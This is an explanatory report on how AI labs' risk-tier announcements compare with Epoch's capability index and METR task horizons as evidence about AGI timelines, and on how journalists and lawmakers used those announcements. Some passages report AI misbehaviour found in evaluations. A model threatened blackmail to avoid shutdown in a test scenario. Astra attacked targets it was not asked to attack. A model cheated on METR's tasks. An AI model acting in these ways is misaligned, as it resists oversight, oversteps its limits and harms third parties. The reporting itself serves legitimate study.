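A single benchmark is useful for a limited time, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. Epoch's index links many benchmarks, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be scored on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks. Epoch estimates their relative difficulty from the results of models tested on several of them.

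Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model should score 50% when C equals D. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. For example, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a steep slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 140 should score 25% on it, and one with a capability of 150 should score 72%.

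The index becomes weak as models approach perfect scores on its benchmarks. By the same formula, a model at 162 should score about 97% on ARC-AGI and one at 167 about 99%, so the benchmark hardly separates them. Epoch needs a steady supply of harder tests to keep comparing the best models. It also scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on nearly every test could drop out of the index. The interval around Claude Fable 5's score is already about twice as wide as the one around o3's.

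Epoch AI also cautions that scores shift when it refits its statistical model, and that developers can train with benchmarks in mind and may cherry-pick the results they report. A point on the index has no meaning outside it. Still, the index has tracked the general trend well. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step.

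### Tier announcements beside the two measures

The table lists the main tier announcements, and some notable models that had none, alongside both measures. The index scores have 90% intervals and the horizons have 95% intervals. Astra's score comes from Epoch's September 2026 page on the model. The horizons for o3, Opus 4 and GPT-5 are METR's estimates from January 2026, and those for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are from its later data file. akimakimov (2026) recorded the horizon for GPT-5.3-Codex in *AGI Progress Journal* in February. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January and February figures are probably a little high.

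| Date | Model | New tier | Epoch index | METR 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | None | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | 143.0 (140.9–144.5) | 101 minutes (58–170) |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology | No score | No estimate |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | None (High in biology again) | 150 by definition | 214 minutes (117–480) |
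| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | 156.2 (153.7–159.7) | About 6.5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | About 12 hours (5–61) |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None | No score | About 17 hours (9–55) |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | None | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | None by October |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None (High in both domains again) | 161.1 (158.7–164.4) | 11 to over 270 hours |
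| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | 167 | None by October |
| November 2026 | No model named | Anthropic's AI research threshold | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Opus 4 and o3 came out five weeks apart, and only Opus 4 got a higher risk tier, ASL-3. Their task horizons are too close to separate. The intervals overlap from 74 to 170 minutes, and the gap between the estimates is about a month of progress if horizons double every 129 days, as in METR's current fit. On Epoch's index, o3 was ahead by four points, or roughly three and a half months of progress, and the intervals don't overlap. The ASL-3 designation was therefore not a sign that Claude had pulled ahead of OpenAI's models.

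The difference came mainly from each company's rules for doubtful cases. The tier tracked general ability no better within Anthropic. Sonnet 4, which stayed at ASL-2, scored 142.3 on the index, 0.7 points behind Opus 4.

OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026. The index puts them about a point apart, which is around a month of progress and well within the error. METR's February figures gave Opus 4.6 a clearly longer task horizon, at 14.5 hours compared with 6.5 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Yet only GPT-5.3-Codex brought a new risk tier.

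Anthropic could not have announced an equivalent tier, because its policy has no threshold for hacking. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.2, had almost the same task horizon as GPT-5.3-Codex (akimakimov calls the change a 1% regression), so OpenAI's first High designation in cybersecurity came without a measurable gain in horizon. A forecaster who noted that day that OpenAI had moved up a tier and Anthropic had not would have learned about the two companies' policies but very little about their models.

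Each tier also covers a wide range of scores on the index. ASL-2 covered 23 points, from Claude 2 at 119.5 to Sonnet 4. From Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5, the best Claude score rose by more than 19 points, but Anthropic announced no higher ASL. At the current rate of 14 points a year, a forecaster who waited for the next tier could miss more than a year of progress.

### Large gains without a new tier

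The most striking gain without a new risk tier came from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Its 80% horizon was about 2.7 times that of Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. On METR's usual trend, a gain of that size takes about six months. The intervals for the two models overlap, so the true gain could be much smaller, but Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index also showed a jump. Wiblin calls the graph of that index the most shocking in the hundreds of pages published with the model, because Mythos Preview appeared to bring six months of progress in three.

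Anthropic had no higher ASL to announce for weapons and no tier for hacking, so the lack of a new tier announcement is little evidence about the model's abilities in either area. It is stronger evidence about AI research, because it reflects a judgement, though a less confident one than before, that the model could not replace Anthropic's research staff. A forecaster could not conclude from the lack of an announcement that progress had been ordinary.

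The absence of a tier does not help explain the jump either. Wiblin argued in July that the jump probably came from the model's size. Mythos is rumoured to have about five times as many parameters as the earlier Opus models, so Anthropic may have trained a very large model sooner than past trends would have predicted. Over the next two months, progress on Anthropic's index seemed to return to its old rate even though staff were using Mythos in their own research. This fits his explanation, though he admits it is only one more data point. METR's November assessment, which included Anthropic's unreleased models, found instead that the pace had roughly doubled. Both sides used scores over time. Anthropic's tier was the same before and after the jump, so it was consistent with either view.

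The absence of a designation is more informative when the threshold is close to what current models can do, keeps the same wording, and covers a skill that the company tests with every release. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity nearly met these conditions in the summer of 2026. Its definition had not changed since April 2025, so when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol at High in July, forecasters had some reason to think that models could not yet break into hardened systems by themselves. Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that Astra could, so even this kind of evidence can go out of date quickly.

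### What forecasters say they use

Wiblin's July review covers seven pieces of evidence about AGI timelines in 2026, and none of them is a tier announcement. They are the AI companies' revenue, METR's horizons, the Mythos jump, Anthropic's reports of AI doing its own engineering, experiments in which AI runs shops and cafés, a mathematical result from OpenAI, and the cost of letting models reason for longer. If he had to pick one number, it would be Epoch's index.

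Epoch AI similarly uses four measures to test whether AI progress has sped up, including its own index, METR's 50% time horizon and a combined score on mathematics benchmarks.

The AI Futures Project originally based its forecast of when an automated coder will arrive on METR's task horizons. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, it added two other methods, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates from estimates of how much AI speeds up coding inside AI companies.

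One member's estimates show how the preferred method works. He thinks AI currently makes coding about twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding about 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. This calculation doesn't use risk tiers, but it does use some of the evidence behind them, because the group takes its estimates partly from surveys in which Anthropic's staff report how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic used such a survey to judge whether Opus 4.6 was close to its research threshold. A forecaster can use the survey answers without waiting for Anthropic to decide what they mean for a tier.

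According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic began using this type of index in its safety-policy evaluations with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's judgement about the research threshold therefore depends partly on the same kind of number that forecasters follow directly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey is harder to interpret on this point, because we can't tell from a median what each person relied on. Its experts gave an 80% chance that AGI, on the Institute's demanding definition, will exist before 2100. If it does, their median date is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. In another 2026 report, the Institute looked at benchmark results to judge whether its experts were keeping up with events, and concluded that the median expert was probably underestimating progress by a lot.

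On Metaculus, about 1,900 people have forecast the date of the first general AI system, while only two answered the question about when Anthropic would report that a model had reached its research levels. The comparison is crude because the AGI question is much older and more famous, but it does not suggest that many forecasters were following the tiers closely.

### Metaculus medians since May 2025

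On 26 July 2026, the Metaculus median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system, the harder milestone. The weakly general median is later than it was in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3. Since then, OpenAI has announced its first High designations in biology and in cybersecurity, and Google has reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off its early warning for weapons. If forecasters had taken each of these as a sign that AGI was close, the median should have moved earlier.

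The designations may have pulled the median earlier while something else pushed it later by more, so the later median doesn't show that they had no effect or made people more sceptical. Forecasters had a lot of other news over those 14 months. GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025 even though it was on trend. According to Wiblin, opinion turned again in December, when programmers found that AI agents had become good enough to leave alone with large projects.

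A median forecast also moves later as time passes without AGI. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2026 thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years from 2026 to 2035. Her median is the end of 2030. If 2026 passes without AGI and she changes nothing else, her median moves six months later, to the middle of 2031. The people who answer a Metaculus question also change over time, and those who stay may rarely update their forecasts.

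One could try to isolate a tier's effect on forecasts by comparing those made just before and just after its announcement. This would not work for Opus 4, because Anthropic published the model, its benchmark scores and its tier on the same day. The best case is OpenAI's warning on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI had not released the model or published any scores, so forecasters had little besides the tier to react to. But it also paused some of its internal work on Astra that day, which might have led some people to expect slower progress. And as the earlier arithmetic showed, an announcement that forecasters expect should barely change their forecasts, so a lack of change could mean that they had already taken it into account.

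### What private tests add

The best argument for paying attention to tiers is that a company can announce one before anyone outside has access to the model, as the Astra warning suggests. METR publishes a horizon only once a model is public, and it doesn't cover every model. By August 2026 it had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it asks readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models. It took 15 days to publish a horizon for Opus 4.6, while OpenAI's warning came nearly four weeks before Astra's release. That head start is valuable to someone who wants to know what the most advanced systems can do now, even though the warning covered only one skill.

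Risk tiers draw on unpublished tests, but it is unclear that this adds much for forecasters. Companies usually publish the scores in a system card when they release the model, so forecasters can read them without the tier label. Outside assessors also see some private material. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, a version without safeguards, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

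METR's reasoning shows how much a tier can depend on the public trend. Because of the cheating, METR had no task horizon it trusted, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Because the benchmarks helped determine the tier, the tier could not be independent evidence about the trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

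Risk tiers are supposed to be most useful when public tests become too easy, but the tests used to assign tiers have also become too easy, as Anthropic found in AI research and OpenAI in biology. Developers then rely on their staff's judgement, which may well be good but gives forecasters no data to plot.

### The test case of cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the best place to check whether tiers add anything, because outsiders measure the same skill. In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that models were doing better on its hacking tasks than the earlier trend implied. It also found that METR's 80% horizon, which is less affected by the shortage of long tasks, was doubling about every 4.2 months.

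In 2026, a forecaster would have learned more about AI hacking ability from AISI's measurements than from companies' risk tiers. OpenAI put its leading models at High in cybersecurity in February and left them there for six months, until its warning about Astra in August. Anthropic had no tier that covered what Mythos Preview could do. Over the same six months, AISI's measurements showed that hacking ability was growing unusually fast. They covered several companies' models and gave a growth rate, which a forecaster can extrapolate.

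Evidence from outside the laboratory was consistent with this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the number of disclosed software vulnerabilities had spiked after Claude Mythos, and took this as a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale. Disclosures are a noisy measure, because people may also have been looking harder, but the world's software can't become too easy a test, as a set of 228 tasks can.

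The Critical designation in September came with new information for forecasters. A trend line on standard tasks could have shown that models were quickly getting better at hacking, but not that Astra could now break through the defences of a real, well-protected browser in under two days. That information came from OpenAI's experiment, and forecasters would have learned just as much about Astra's ability if OpenAI had published the same results and kept it at High.

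AISI then measured how often models attack targets outside their assignment, which neither tiers nor horizons capture well. According to The Next Web, it tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a software supply-chain attack on targets it had not been asked to attack, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures reflect both a model's ability to carry out such an attack and its willingness to do so. They are more useful for deciding how to supervise a model than for estimating when AGI will arrive, but they allow a much finer comparison than the High and Critical tiers do.

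In cybersecurity, then, public measurements give forecasters most of the information they would get from a tier, and often sooner. Forecasters have much less public evidence in biology. Neither METR nor Epoch sets out to measure whether a novice could grow a virus with a model's help, and laboratory trials such as the one by Hong and colleagues are slow and rare. Someone who follows the public measures is therefore more likely to learn something new from a change of tier in biology, even if it is not about AGI.

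## How have journalists reported tier announcements?

Most people hear about a new tier from a news report, so what they learn depends on how the reporter condenses the company's documents. In 2025 reporters usually named the danger and mentioned that the company was unsure, but they rarely brought up AGI. Risk tiers and AGI became harder to separate in September 2026, when OpenAI released its first Critical model and its president told journalists the same day that AGI might have arrived. The articles discussed here are examples, so they show which mistakes reporters make but not how common each one is.

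### Six reports from 2025

Four of the examples cover Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 in May 2025. Perrigo interviewed the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, for TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Crouse (2025) wrote *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* for the business technology site TechRepublic. The other two are *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model Claude Opus*, from the newswire RTTNews, and *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries*, from the Zimbabwean technology site Techzim.

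Two more articles cover OpenAI's High designation for ChatGPT agent that July: Nolan's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Fortune, 2025) and a short Semafor item, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025).

| Report | Precautionary wording | Danger named | Link to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo | Kept, with Kaplan's "we can't rule it out" | Novices making biological weapons | None |
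| Crouse | Kept, but tilted towards reassurance | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | None |
| RTTNews | Kept | The same four kinds of weapon | None |
| Techzim | Kept | The same four, with detail on biology | Not by name, but it ends "The age of powerful AI is here" |
| Nolan | Missing from the headline, present lower down | Novices making known biological or chemical threats | None |
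| Semafor | Kept | A novice causing severe biological harm | None |

Perrigo's article is the most useful of the six. He quoted Kaplan explaining the rule for doubtful cases and reported that Anthropic could return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing justified it. He also reported that Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 for models that posed major national security risks or could carry out AI research by themselves, so readers interested in AGI could see that the more relevant level was still ahead. The article is weaker on Kaplan's most alarming remark, that Anthropic's modelling suggested someone might be able to synthesise "something like COVID" with the model's help, because Perrigo did not mention that every plan in Anthropic's planning exercise had contained at least one critical failure.

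Some readers could not check that remark right away. According to Obsolete, TIME published the article before Anthropic had announced Opus 4, apparently because of a mix-up over time zones, then took it down and restored it later that morning.

Crouse made a small mistake in the other direction. She wrote that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold, but Anthropic had said it did not yet know whether the model had. A forecaster who relied on her article could have dismissed the activation as a formality, even though Opus 4 had done much better than earlier models in the planning exercise.

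### When a level sounds like a score

RTTNews wrongly called ASL-3 Anthropic's "highest-tier" safety protocol. The policy already had an ASL-4 above it, although Anthropic had not yet specified the safeguards for that level. Techzim's phrase, "highest internal safety level yet", was accurate, but it meant only that the company had moved up one level from ASL-2.

Both phrases make the level sound like a grade Opus 4 had earned. Readers may conclude that Claude has almost no further to go if they take ASL-3 for the top of the scale, or that it has made an exceptional leap if they know only that the level is a record. Techzim encouraged the second conclusion by following its account of the safeguards with a list of the model's achievements, including coding benchmark scores and seven hours of unsupervised programming, though Anthropic had not based the tier on any of them.

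Techzim also quoted the 2.53× uplift from the planning exercise, which is more evidence than the other reports gave. It didn't mention that Anthropic considered the risk acceptable below 2.8×, so readers would probably take 2.53× as proof of danger.

### How "cannot rule out" becomes "can"

Nolan's headline said that ChatGPT agent "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development", and her second paragraph said the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. OpenAI had not established that the model had this ability, but the mistake is natural for a reporter who looks up OpenAI's definition of High and applies it to the model.

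Nolan corrected the headline later in the article, where she quoted OpenAI's phrase "precautionary approach" and reported that one of its safety researchers, Keren Gu, had said the company lacked definitive evidence. Someone who saw only the headline would have believed the opposite. OpenAI's staff had also made the story harder to summarise. Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, wrote that "the risk is very real" but also that the company couldn't say for sure whether the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm.

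Semafor's coverage was only a few sentences long but still conveyed the uncertainty. It wrote that the model "might" raise the risk, that OpenAI was "treating" it as High, and that the model "could potentially" help a novice. Its one slip was to give designing a virus as an example of the harm, which is closer to OpenAI's Critical level than to High.

Neither Nolan nor Semafor compared ChatGPT agent with o3, which had done about as well on most of the biology tests. Semafor called the agent "more scientifically knowledgeable". The missing comparison matters more to a forecaster than the missing hedge, because without it, a change in OpenAI's caution looked like a jump in the model's ability.

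A year later, Help Net Security reported OpenAI's August 2026 warning about Astra more carefully, using "potential" in the headline and "cannot rule out" in the first paragraph. But it listed persuasion among the risks that the Preparedness Framework covers, and the framework had stopped covering persuasion in April 2025.

By September, journalists could correctly write "can", because OpenAI had found that Astra met the Critical threshold. But Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), published on 1 September, overstated the finding. It reported that Astra represented a "critical" cybersecurity risk, "the first time any model has posed such a risk". OpenAI had written only that Astra was "the first model we are designating at this level". The level refers to a capability, and OpenAI considered the remaining risk low enough for release, given its safeguards.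 OpenAI had also not ranked other companies' models, and Anthropic had no hacking threshold for its models to cross.

News reports that shorten a tier's definition can also make the tier seem easier to reach. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*, Critical meant that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws without human intervention. The article leaves out the condition that the model do so in many hardened systems. Without that condition, the description might also fit GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High.

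### The blackmail test

Besides the weapons tests, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 described a fictional scenario that drew reporters' attention. In it, the model learned that it faced being shut down and that an engineer was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, according to Techzim. RTTNews adds that the scenario left the model few options, and that with more freedom it generally preferred ethical responses, such as appealing to the company's leadership.

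The blackmail test played no part in the ASL-3 decision, which concerned people misusing the model rather than the model acting on its own. The ASL-3 classifiers would not have stopped a blackmail attempt.

RTTNews moved from the activation to the blackmail test without explaining that they were separate, and Techzim treated both as parts of one "safety escalation". A reader could conclude that Anthropic had raised the level because Claude had started resisting its creators. That story is more dramatic and bears more directly on AGI, since a system that schemes to survive sounds like an independent mind. Perrigo left the test out. Crouse avoided the confusion by putting it under its own heading and explaining that Anthropic's engineers had written blackmail into the scenario as a last resort. She thought people misusing the model were a more likely threat than the model blackmailing someone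 unprompted.

### What Brockman claimed about Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI co-founder and president Greg Brockman predicted that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and said "it might be about this model". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, which took his words from The Verge, also quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there". He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios used in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

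*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that he connected the AGI era to computer use, meaning Astra's ability to fill in forms, work through spreadsheets and navigate websites as a person would. He also thought that AGI had arrived piece by piece, not in the single moment he had once expected. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, adds that he pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. His reasons had little to do with hacking, whereas the Critical designation rested on working attacks against a browser and an operating system. OpenAI did not mention AGI when it announced the designation.

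The designation was a formal finding under a written definition, while the AGI remark was one executive's opinion. Not long before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, while suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

Several reporters treated the tier and the AGI remark separately. Horne (2026) listed the Critical threshold and Greg Brockman's remark about AGI as separate points in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* for Android Authority, and noted that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI. Axios presented the remark as Brockman's personal belief and explained the tier elsewhere in the story. Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, was firmer than most of Brockman's words supported, but the article quoted him leaving the question to the reader.

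TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the AGI claim and the Critical rating in the same headline, which continues "its first Critical-rated cybersecurity model". Nothing in the headline is false, but a reader who doesn't know how the tiers work could take the rating as official confirmation of the AGI claim. A reporter could argue that the two are connected, since Astra worked on its browser attack for 41 hours, and the persistence and planning this took would be useful in many jobs. But the reporter would need evidence that Astra does as well on long tasks where success is harder to check than whether a program has broken.

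Reporters also used different definitions of AGI to assess the claim. Constantin wrote that OpenAI defines it as systems "generally smarter than humans". Forlini wrote that OpenAI had once defined it as a system that could do all economically valuable work at least as well as people. According to Information Age, OpenAI's charter requires only that AI outperform humans at "most" such work, which is an easier standard. Hindustan Times defined AGI as software that outperforms humans at "a wide range of tasks", which is easier still. The same model could meet the Hindustan Times definition and fail the one Forlini gave.

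### ARC Prize's reply

ARC Prize, the non-profit behind ARC-AGI-3, published its results on launch day. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scores 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that determines, among other things, what the model can remember between steps. With the Standard harness, all models work through one bare-bones interface, and each chooses for itself what to write down and carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations.

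Astra's higher score spread faster. Forlini reported 98.6% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and several outlets, including The Next Web, compared 99.9% with the same 7.8%, although the older model's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web later corrected itself in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times the older model's score, while the mismatched figures suggested nearly thirteen times. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If so, a near-perfect score is a poor reason for singling out Astra as AGI.

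With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress towards generalisation but wrote "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which Astra did not fully do. Even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

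Some sceptical coverage also overstated its case. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* described the Provider Adapter as inaccessible to rival developers and attributed Astra's scores to heavy prompt optimisation. But The Next Web found that the adapter uses documented features any developer can call, and ARC Prize attributed the gap to what the model could carry over between steps.

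### Marcus's reply

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, responded on the day of the launch with *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He accepted that Astra looked like a genuine advance, and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had long recommended. But he did not regard success on ARC-AGI as proof of AGI. He wanted to know how robust the ability was, and expected many failures on open-ended, real-world tasks.

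Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Marcus objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, and Fortune (2026) reports that he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang did have one, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Brockman then reshared Huang's post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", so his claim did not depend on what Astra in particular could do.

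Marcus judged Astra by ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet in December 2024, and estimated that it met one or two. The tasks, listed in gleem's Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't a programmer, and producing a Pulitzer-calibre book. None of them involves hacking or weapons, so a model could reach Critical in cybersecurity without completing any of them.

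In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester argues that Marcus is moving the goalposts, because he helped write a different definition of AGI and then switched to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The last criticism is fair for writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, which very few skilled people could do, but not for following a film. Marcus had also published the list long before Astra existed. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* gave its Spanish-speaking readers a balanced account. It reported both ARC-AGI-3 scores, explained why they differed, and described the ten tasks as a proposal and not an accepted standard.

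## How have lawmakers used tier announcements to argue that AGI is urgent?

Lawmakers have rarely used tier announcements to argue that AGI is urgent. The hearing, letters and bills from 2025 and 2026 that come closest rely mostly on hacking incidents, safety experiments and the forecasts of AI executives. Senator Bernie Sanders used the name of a tier in August 2026, but he did so to accuse AI companies of breaking their promises.

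A lawmaker might cite a tier to argue that AI is already dangerous, that AGI is near, or that companies cannot regulate themselves. Each claim needs different evidence. Astra's working attacks support the claim that AI is already dangerous, and the automated-research thresholds are relevant to whether AGI is near. Whether companies can regulate themselves depends on what they do after an announcement.

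### The House hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025, a month after Anthropic activated ASL-3, its co-founder and head of policy, Jack Clark, testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), none of the witnesses or members mentioned ASL-3, although several treated AGI as an emergency.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* and described its rogue machines as a form of AGI. He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and comply with the laws that apply to people. Another Democrat, Ritchie Torres, wanted the country to pursue AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project because he expected the first country to reach superintelligence to set the rules for everyone else. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, thought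 that anyone who didn't feel urgency wasn't paying attention.

Clark gave the only dated forecast. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) described "powerful AI" as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and said he believed it "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". Under questioning the same morning, he was less careful, telling one member that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology to arrive" at the end of 2026. He gave no evidence for the timing in either statement.

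Congress was about to vote on a budget bill to which Republicans had attached a moratorium on state AI laws, and members asked the witnesses whether the moratorium was wise. Clark preferred a federal law, but thought that without one Congress should leave the states free to act, because his forecast left so little time. Six days later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium. Many senators had reasons unrelated to AGI, such as protecting children online, so the vote is weak evidence of how far Clark's date persuaded anyone.

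Members were also alarmed by the blackmail test on Claude Opus 4, which Clark described. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked whether he should worry that his computer might turn on him. Clark told him not to worry, saying that American companies do and publish this kind of research, whereas nobody would hear about the same behaviour in a Chinese model. The test had played no part in the tier decision but made more of an impression than the decision did, as it had in some of the press coverage in May.

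The members came closest to discussing a risk tier when Nathaniel Moran, another Republican, asked where the red line was. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, put it at an AGI-level system that could build its own successors. Clark added that nobody would want the next system to be designed by one that occasionally tries to blackmail people. Anthropic's policy already had thresholds for automated research, and the company had found in its May tests that Opus 4 was far from able to do even a junior researcher's job. Nobody told the members about this finding, which was the most relevant part of the ASL-3 documents for a committee worried about AGI.

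Clark's written statement used biology scores to compare Claude with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, DeepSeek's updated R1 model scored about 22 out of 100, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored about 50, and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had left at ASL-2, scored over 80. He also reported that R1 refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while the two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

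Clark then pointed out that DeepSeek, unlike the leading American developers, had not published a policy requiring it to test its models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards. He used the safety policies behind the tiers as a reason to trust American companies more than Chinese ones. A year later, Sanders cited the same kind of policy as a reason not to trust the American companies.

### The RAISE Act and Altman's warning

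The debate in New York was about whether AI was dangerous, and AGI hardly came up. The state legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which requires the largest AI companies to write safety protocols for severe risks, and the bill awaited the governor's signature. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after OpenAI first designated a product High in biology, the bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, issued a statement through the New York State Senate, *Sam Altman is Right—We Must Pass the RAISE Act* (2025).

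Gounardes and Bores were answering Sam Altman, who had warned that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant" and complained that the world was not taking his company seriously. They replied that they were taking it seriously, and that Altman and other AI leaders were "making the case for us". They did not mention ChatGPT agent, the High designation or AGI, but their background notes cite the International AI Safety Report, which warned of biological attacks and of society losing control of AI. The notes also cite another report's warning that the chance to set up effective governance might not last indefinitely.

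The designation would have been a more formal source than a chief executive's remark, since OpenAI had made it under a written definition. But it would have been more awkward to use because it was only precautionary, and OpenAI had applied the safeguards without any law requiring them. Opponents of the bill could have taken those voluntary safeguards as a sign that the law was unnecessary. Politicians can also usually find better short, alarming quotes in interviews than in system cards.

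### Sanders's "critical threshold"

On 10 August 2026, three days after OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, Sanders wrote to Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. He asked them to pause AI development and warned that the Senate would act if they didn't. Axios saw the letter first, and its article *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) presented it as part of the progressive campaign on AI ahead of the November elections.

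One sentence in the letter looks like a reference to OpenAI's announcement. "AI capabilities HAVE reached a critical threshold," wrote Sanders (2026), with the capitals. It directly follows three promises that he quotes back to the companies:

- In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with its safety procedures.
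- In 2025 Meta promised to stop development if a model reached "the critical risk threshold" and the risk could not be mitigated.
- In 2025 OpenAI promised to halt further development until strong safeguards were in place if capabilities ever reached a "critical" threshold.

Sanders goes on, "That moment is here." So the word "critical" does come from the companies' tiers, and readers would naturally take this to mean that the companies' own conditions for stopping had been met. But he doesn't mention Astra or OpenAI's announcement, and he says that AI in general has reached "a" critical threshold. He supports the claim with a remark by the head of the CIA, who had compared AI models to "digital nuclear weapons". Elsewhere in the letter he cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta had reported, and a new study in which researchers used AI to create viruses.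 He does not connect the study with any of the three companies' models.

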